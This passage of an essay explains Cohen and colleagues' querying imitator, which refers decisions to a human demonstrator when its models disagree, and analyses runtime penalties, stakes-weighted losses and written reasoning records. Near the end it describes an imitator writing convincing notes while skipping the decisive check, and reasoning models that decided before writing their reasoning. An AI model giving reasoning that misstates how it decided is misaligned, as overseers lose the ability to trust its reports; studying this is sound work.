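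If π stands for a kept model, the imitator takes act a by itself with probability min π(a), the minimum over all kept models. It asks her with probability

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a), summed over all acts a

Suppose it keeps two models at the office, one that follows the demonstrator's reasoning to the end and the calibrated shortcut.

| Hard case | Deliberating model | Shortcut | Imitator decides by itself | Imitator asks her |
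|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would refuse | Refuses: 100% | Refuses: 10% | Refuses: 10% | 90% |
| She would agree | Agrees: 100% | Agrees: 90% | Agrees: 90% | 10% |

The imitator refers an average of 18 of the 100 hard cases to her and makes no mistakes. The shortcut alone makes 18 errors when it samples, so the imitator in effect replaces each of those errors with a referral. People also gain nothing by resubmitting a refused request, because she refuses it whenever the imitator refers it to her.

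The method saves the demonstrator 82 of her 100 hours but no computation, because the imitator has to run the deliberating model on every hard case to find out that the two models disagree. As she answers more questions, the shortcut loses weight, and the imitator stops asking once it drops the shortcut.

#### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the true model, which matches the demonstrator's policy, and let A be the number of possible acts.

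Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is the probability of a question at step t, then

expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps ≤ A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, questions have to become rarer, although they may never stop completely.

Theorem 2 concerns whether the imitator keeps the true model:

probability that the true model is always among those kept ≥ 1 − α/w

The developers should therefore set α far below w, which they have to estimate.

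Theorem 5 limits the probability of bad events. Suppose an event would have probability b over the first t steps if the demonstrator made every decision. Write s for the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and y for t²s/(27b). With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays among those kept is at most

t²s / (log y − 3 log log(1 + y^(1/3)))³

This limit approaches zero as b does. The theorem also requires that the demonstrator and her surroundings react to an act the same way no matter who chose it.

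This guarantee suits disasters because it doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. But its bound shrinks very slowly as b falls, roughly as 1/(log(1/b))³.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the method on an invented travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing yes or no for each of four features, such as vegetarian food or a Michelin star. She says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature, which allows 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations become strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities.

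With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needs a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation, so the imitator made it unaided with probability 0.11, the lowest of these.

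The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, which is uninformative because the sum can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps anyway. Theorem 5 is informative only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below roughly 1 in 10^(10^19). Theorem 2 is much stronger here, limiting the probability of ever dropping the true model to about 5 in a billion. The toy result is encouraging, but all its models take equally long to run, and every client makes requests frequently.

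#### How a runtime penalty interferes

A hard limit on running time, such as the linear-time limit Cohen and colleagues suggest, makes the imitator computable but can exclude the true model. If the demonstrator's reasoning exceeds the limit, only shortcuts remain in the office example. Two shortcuts that give refusal probabilities of 5% and 20% still disagree, so the imitator asks her what to do in 15% of the hard cases. As her answers come in, the surviving shortcuts converge on a refusal probability of 10%. The lowest probabilities they give are then 10% for refusing and 90% for agreeing, which add up to 1, so the imitator stops asking and makes 18 errors per 100 hard cases.

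The imitator asks the demonstrator only when its models disagree, so it doesn't ask when they agree that a decision is uncertain. This makes sense for the restaurants, where the demonstrator's choices are random, but not for the chemist's order, where the answer looks random only because the predictor lacks the time to work it out.

A soft penalty keeps the true model on the list but lowers its prior weight, w. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limits in Theorem 1 and Theorem 5 depend on a factor that grows as 1/w⁴ in the worst case. S_Kt's penalty of 0.44 bits on deliberation multiplies that factor by about 3.4. With g = 20, the penalty is 8.9 bits and multiplies the factor by about 48 billion. If the developers don't lower α to account for the 8.9-bit penalty, Theorem 2's limit on the chance of dropping the true model rises about 470-fold.

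Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better dependence on w is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator make every decision during an initial training period. The true model's weight grows exponentially if many wrong models disagree with her early on, but very slowly if each wrong model fails at a different step. At the office, 10,000 ordinary requests would include only one hard case on average, so training on them would hardly separate a deliberating model from a shortcut.

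A fixed penalty per second can even remove the true model during training. Suppose the deliberating model and the shortcut start with equal weight, and the developers subtract 0.0002 bits for every second a model runs. In each hard case, the deliberating model gains 0.469 bits on the shortcut by predicting better but loses 0.72 bits for its running time. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator drops it after about 186 hard cases and never asks about a hard case again. Penalizing computation only after comparing the models' answers wouldn't help, since the weights would fall just the same. Developers who want both features would have to leave running time out of the weights and accept the computing bill.

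#### Simpler ways to decide when to ask

At the office, a quick look shows which requests are hard. The imitator could send all of those to the demonstrator, which would take her 100 hours per million requests instead of 18. This needs no model of her reasoning and no realizability assumption, but it doesn't work if hard requests look ordinary.

The imitator could also request human input whenever the shortcut assigns its most likely act a probability below 95%. That would flag the office's hard cases but miss the sale of a poison, because the shortcut assigns a 99% probability to approving it. A threshold above 99% would flag the sale, but it would also require human input on every harmless decision where the shortcut is 99% confident.

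Picking questions at random is easier still and gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. But if the imitator asks the demonstrator about 1 in every 100 requests, the demonstrator answers 10,000 questions per million requests, and on average only one of those is a hard case.

Every version also has practical drawbacks. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai and Cohen agreed that an earlier version of the querying imitator would resemble a person with amnesia who can only consult past actions and notes. A demonstrator who steps in for one decision may not know about the chemist's previous orders, because she didn't handle them. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Hoque and others on grouping questions, which interrupts the demonstrator less often but takes more questions in total.

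### Weighting errors by their stakes

Developers can multiply the log loss on each decision by a weight W that reflects the stakes. Under a fixed price per second, a predictor then keeps following the demonstrator's reasoning if

W × d > k(C − 1)

At k = 0.0002, the hour of reasoning adds a penalty of 0.72 bits. The office's hard cases need a weight of only about 1.5 to justify it. The weight must be about 9 if an hour's thought corrects her first answer 1% of the time, and about 63 if it does so 0.1% of the time.

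Weights proportional to harm would be large enough for all the borderline decisions described earlier. If an error that does 3 hours of harm has a weight of 1, an error that does 1,000 hours of harm has a weight of 333. The predictor would then deliberate for much the same reason as the demonstrator.

The weights must be much larger if the penalty depends on the longest case. At k = 0.00001, preserving deliberation on the 100 hard cases requires a weight of about 770, because the network performs the long calculation on all one million requests.

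#### Who chooses the weights

Someone has to judge the stakes of every decision in the training data. The demonstrator could write down a quick estimate before she starts thinking, or developers could give a high weight to whole classes of requests, such as all orders for toxic chemicals. Either method misses requests that look harmless until someone thinks about them.

The time she takes is easier to measure, since a computer can log it. Weighting by time would protect the chemist's order, but it would also direct computation toward decisions like the color of a wall and miss the nurse who stops a drip within a second. The fee appeals wouldn't get much computation, because following her reasoning there doesn't reduce log loss at any weight.

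Jessica Taylor's proposal on Arbital for "selective similarity metrics" also gives some aspects of an imitation more weight than others, because matching a person in every respect wastes effort. This would partly answer Dai's question about values and quirks. Cohen found her ideas interesting but said they concerned how to approximate ideal prediction with limited computation, a problem he was setting aside.

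Developers would have to reward an imitator for refusing the same requests as the demonstrator, because the sampling shortcut already matches her overall refusal rate.

#### Effects on calibration

If loss weights depend only on how a request looks before anyone decides, they don't distort the probabilities for requests that a predictor can tell apart. Counting the loss on one kind of request twenty times instead of once doesn't change the best forecast for it.

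Weights that depend on the decision do distort them. Suppose developers count the loss on each refusal 20 times because a missed refusal is so dangerous. If refusals make up a share p of look-alike cases, the best single forecast is no longer p but

Wp / (Wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and W = 20, this is about 69%. An imitator that always takes the most likely action therefore refuses all 100 hard requests. If it samples its actions instead, it grants about 3 of the 10 requests she would refuse and refuses about 62 of the 90 she would grant.

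This can happen by accident if people assign weights in hindsight. An order that turned out to come from a poisoner gets a high weight, and an identical-looking order from a chemist gets a low one, so the weight depends on the outcome of the reasoning. Developers who want calibrated forecasts need someone to set the weights before the demonstrator decides.

Some might accept the distortion. Counting each refusal 20 times raises the shortcut's loss from 0.469 to about 2.6 weighted bits per hard case, so the runtime penalty must be more than five times as high before the predictor stops following her reasoning. Above that penalty, the imitator errs toward refusing, and people can usually appeal a refusal.

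Heavy weights also exaggerate small amounts of evidence. Counting 100 hard cases 20 times each treats them like 2,000 independent cases. A rule that fits the 100 cases 3 bits better by luck would normally gain a factor of 8 over other rules, but with these weights it gains 60 bits, a factor of about a billion billion. The developers might then select a rule based on a coincidence, such as one that refuses chemists whose surnames start with a particular letter. Collecting more hard cases avoids this but takes more of the demonstrator's time.

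### Recording the deliberation

If the demonstrator writes down her reasoning as she goes, a predictor has to predict both her decision and each line she writes. These lines, like her letters, increase the predictive loss from taking a shortcut. The record also divides one long calculation into shorter ones, because each prediction can start from the lines already written.

Suppose she writes one line a minute, and each line contains 5 bits that nobody could predict without doing that minute's reasoning. Predicting a line well takes 60 seconds of computing and saves 5 bits, which is worthwhile if the runtime penalty is below about 0.083 bits per second. That threshold is about 640 times the one for following a whole hour of unrecorded reasoning. Once the lines are written, predicting the decision itself takes at most another minute, so saving its 0.469 bits is worthwhile at a penalty about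 60 times the threshold for the unrecorded hour.

This helps most with sudden reasoning, because each minute's work now lowers the log loss on that minute's line, so the predictor no longer has to finish the whole hour's work to gain anything.

The record also makes each rare case provide more evidence. A deliberating program that is 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut needed 2,134 hard cases under S_Kt. With about 300 extra bits in each case, it needs only 4, which arrive in about 40,000 requests instead of 21 million. A network that does the same amount of computation for every prediction can also be smaller, because it needs to do only a minute of reasoning at a time instead of an hour.

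A querying imitator could also use the lines. If one model flags a suspicious quantity in the chemist's order and another doesn't, they disagree on that line, and the demonstrator could check the quantity in a minute instead of judging the whole order again.

The main burden falls on the demonstrator, who has to write everything down, and writing may change how she decides. She might leave out a suspicion she can't defend, or add reasons after she has made up her mind. For some judgments, such as the one about the forged signature, she writes no reasoning and the record contains only her verdict.

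An imitator can also make mistakes in its own notes. In use, it continues from lines it wrote itself instead of lines written by the person it imitates, so one wrong line can cause errors in all the later ones. If each line has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 45% of 60-line records will contain at least one.

An imitator can predict the written reasoning well without basing its decision on it. The reasoning models Ri and colleagues studied had often settled on refusing or complying before they wrote any reasoning. Developers could test an imitator for this by changing a decisive line of the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes.

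Even a faithful record protects reasoning only where it improves the prediction of recorded lines enough to justify its runtime. Suppose 59 of the 60 lines are easy to predict, and the other says whether the quantity is too large for the chemist's experiment. The demonstrator decides this by silently comparing figures for half an hour. Predicting that line takes 1,800 seconds and saves only the original 0.469 bits, so a predictor stops making the comparison when the runtime penalty exceeds about 0.00026 bits per second. It can still reproduce the other 59 lines perfectly. The imitator then writes a convincing page of notes, states that the quantity is fine, and usually grants the order.
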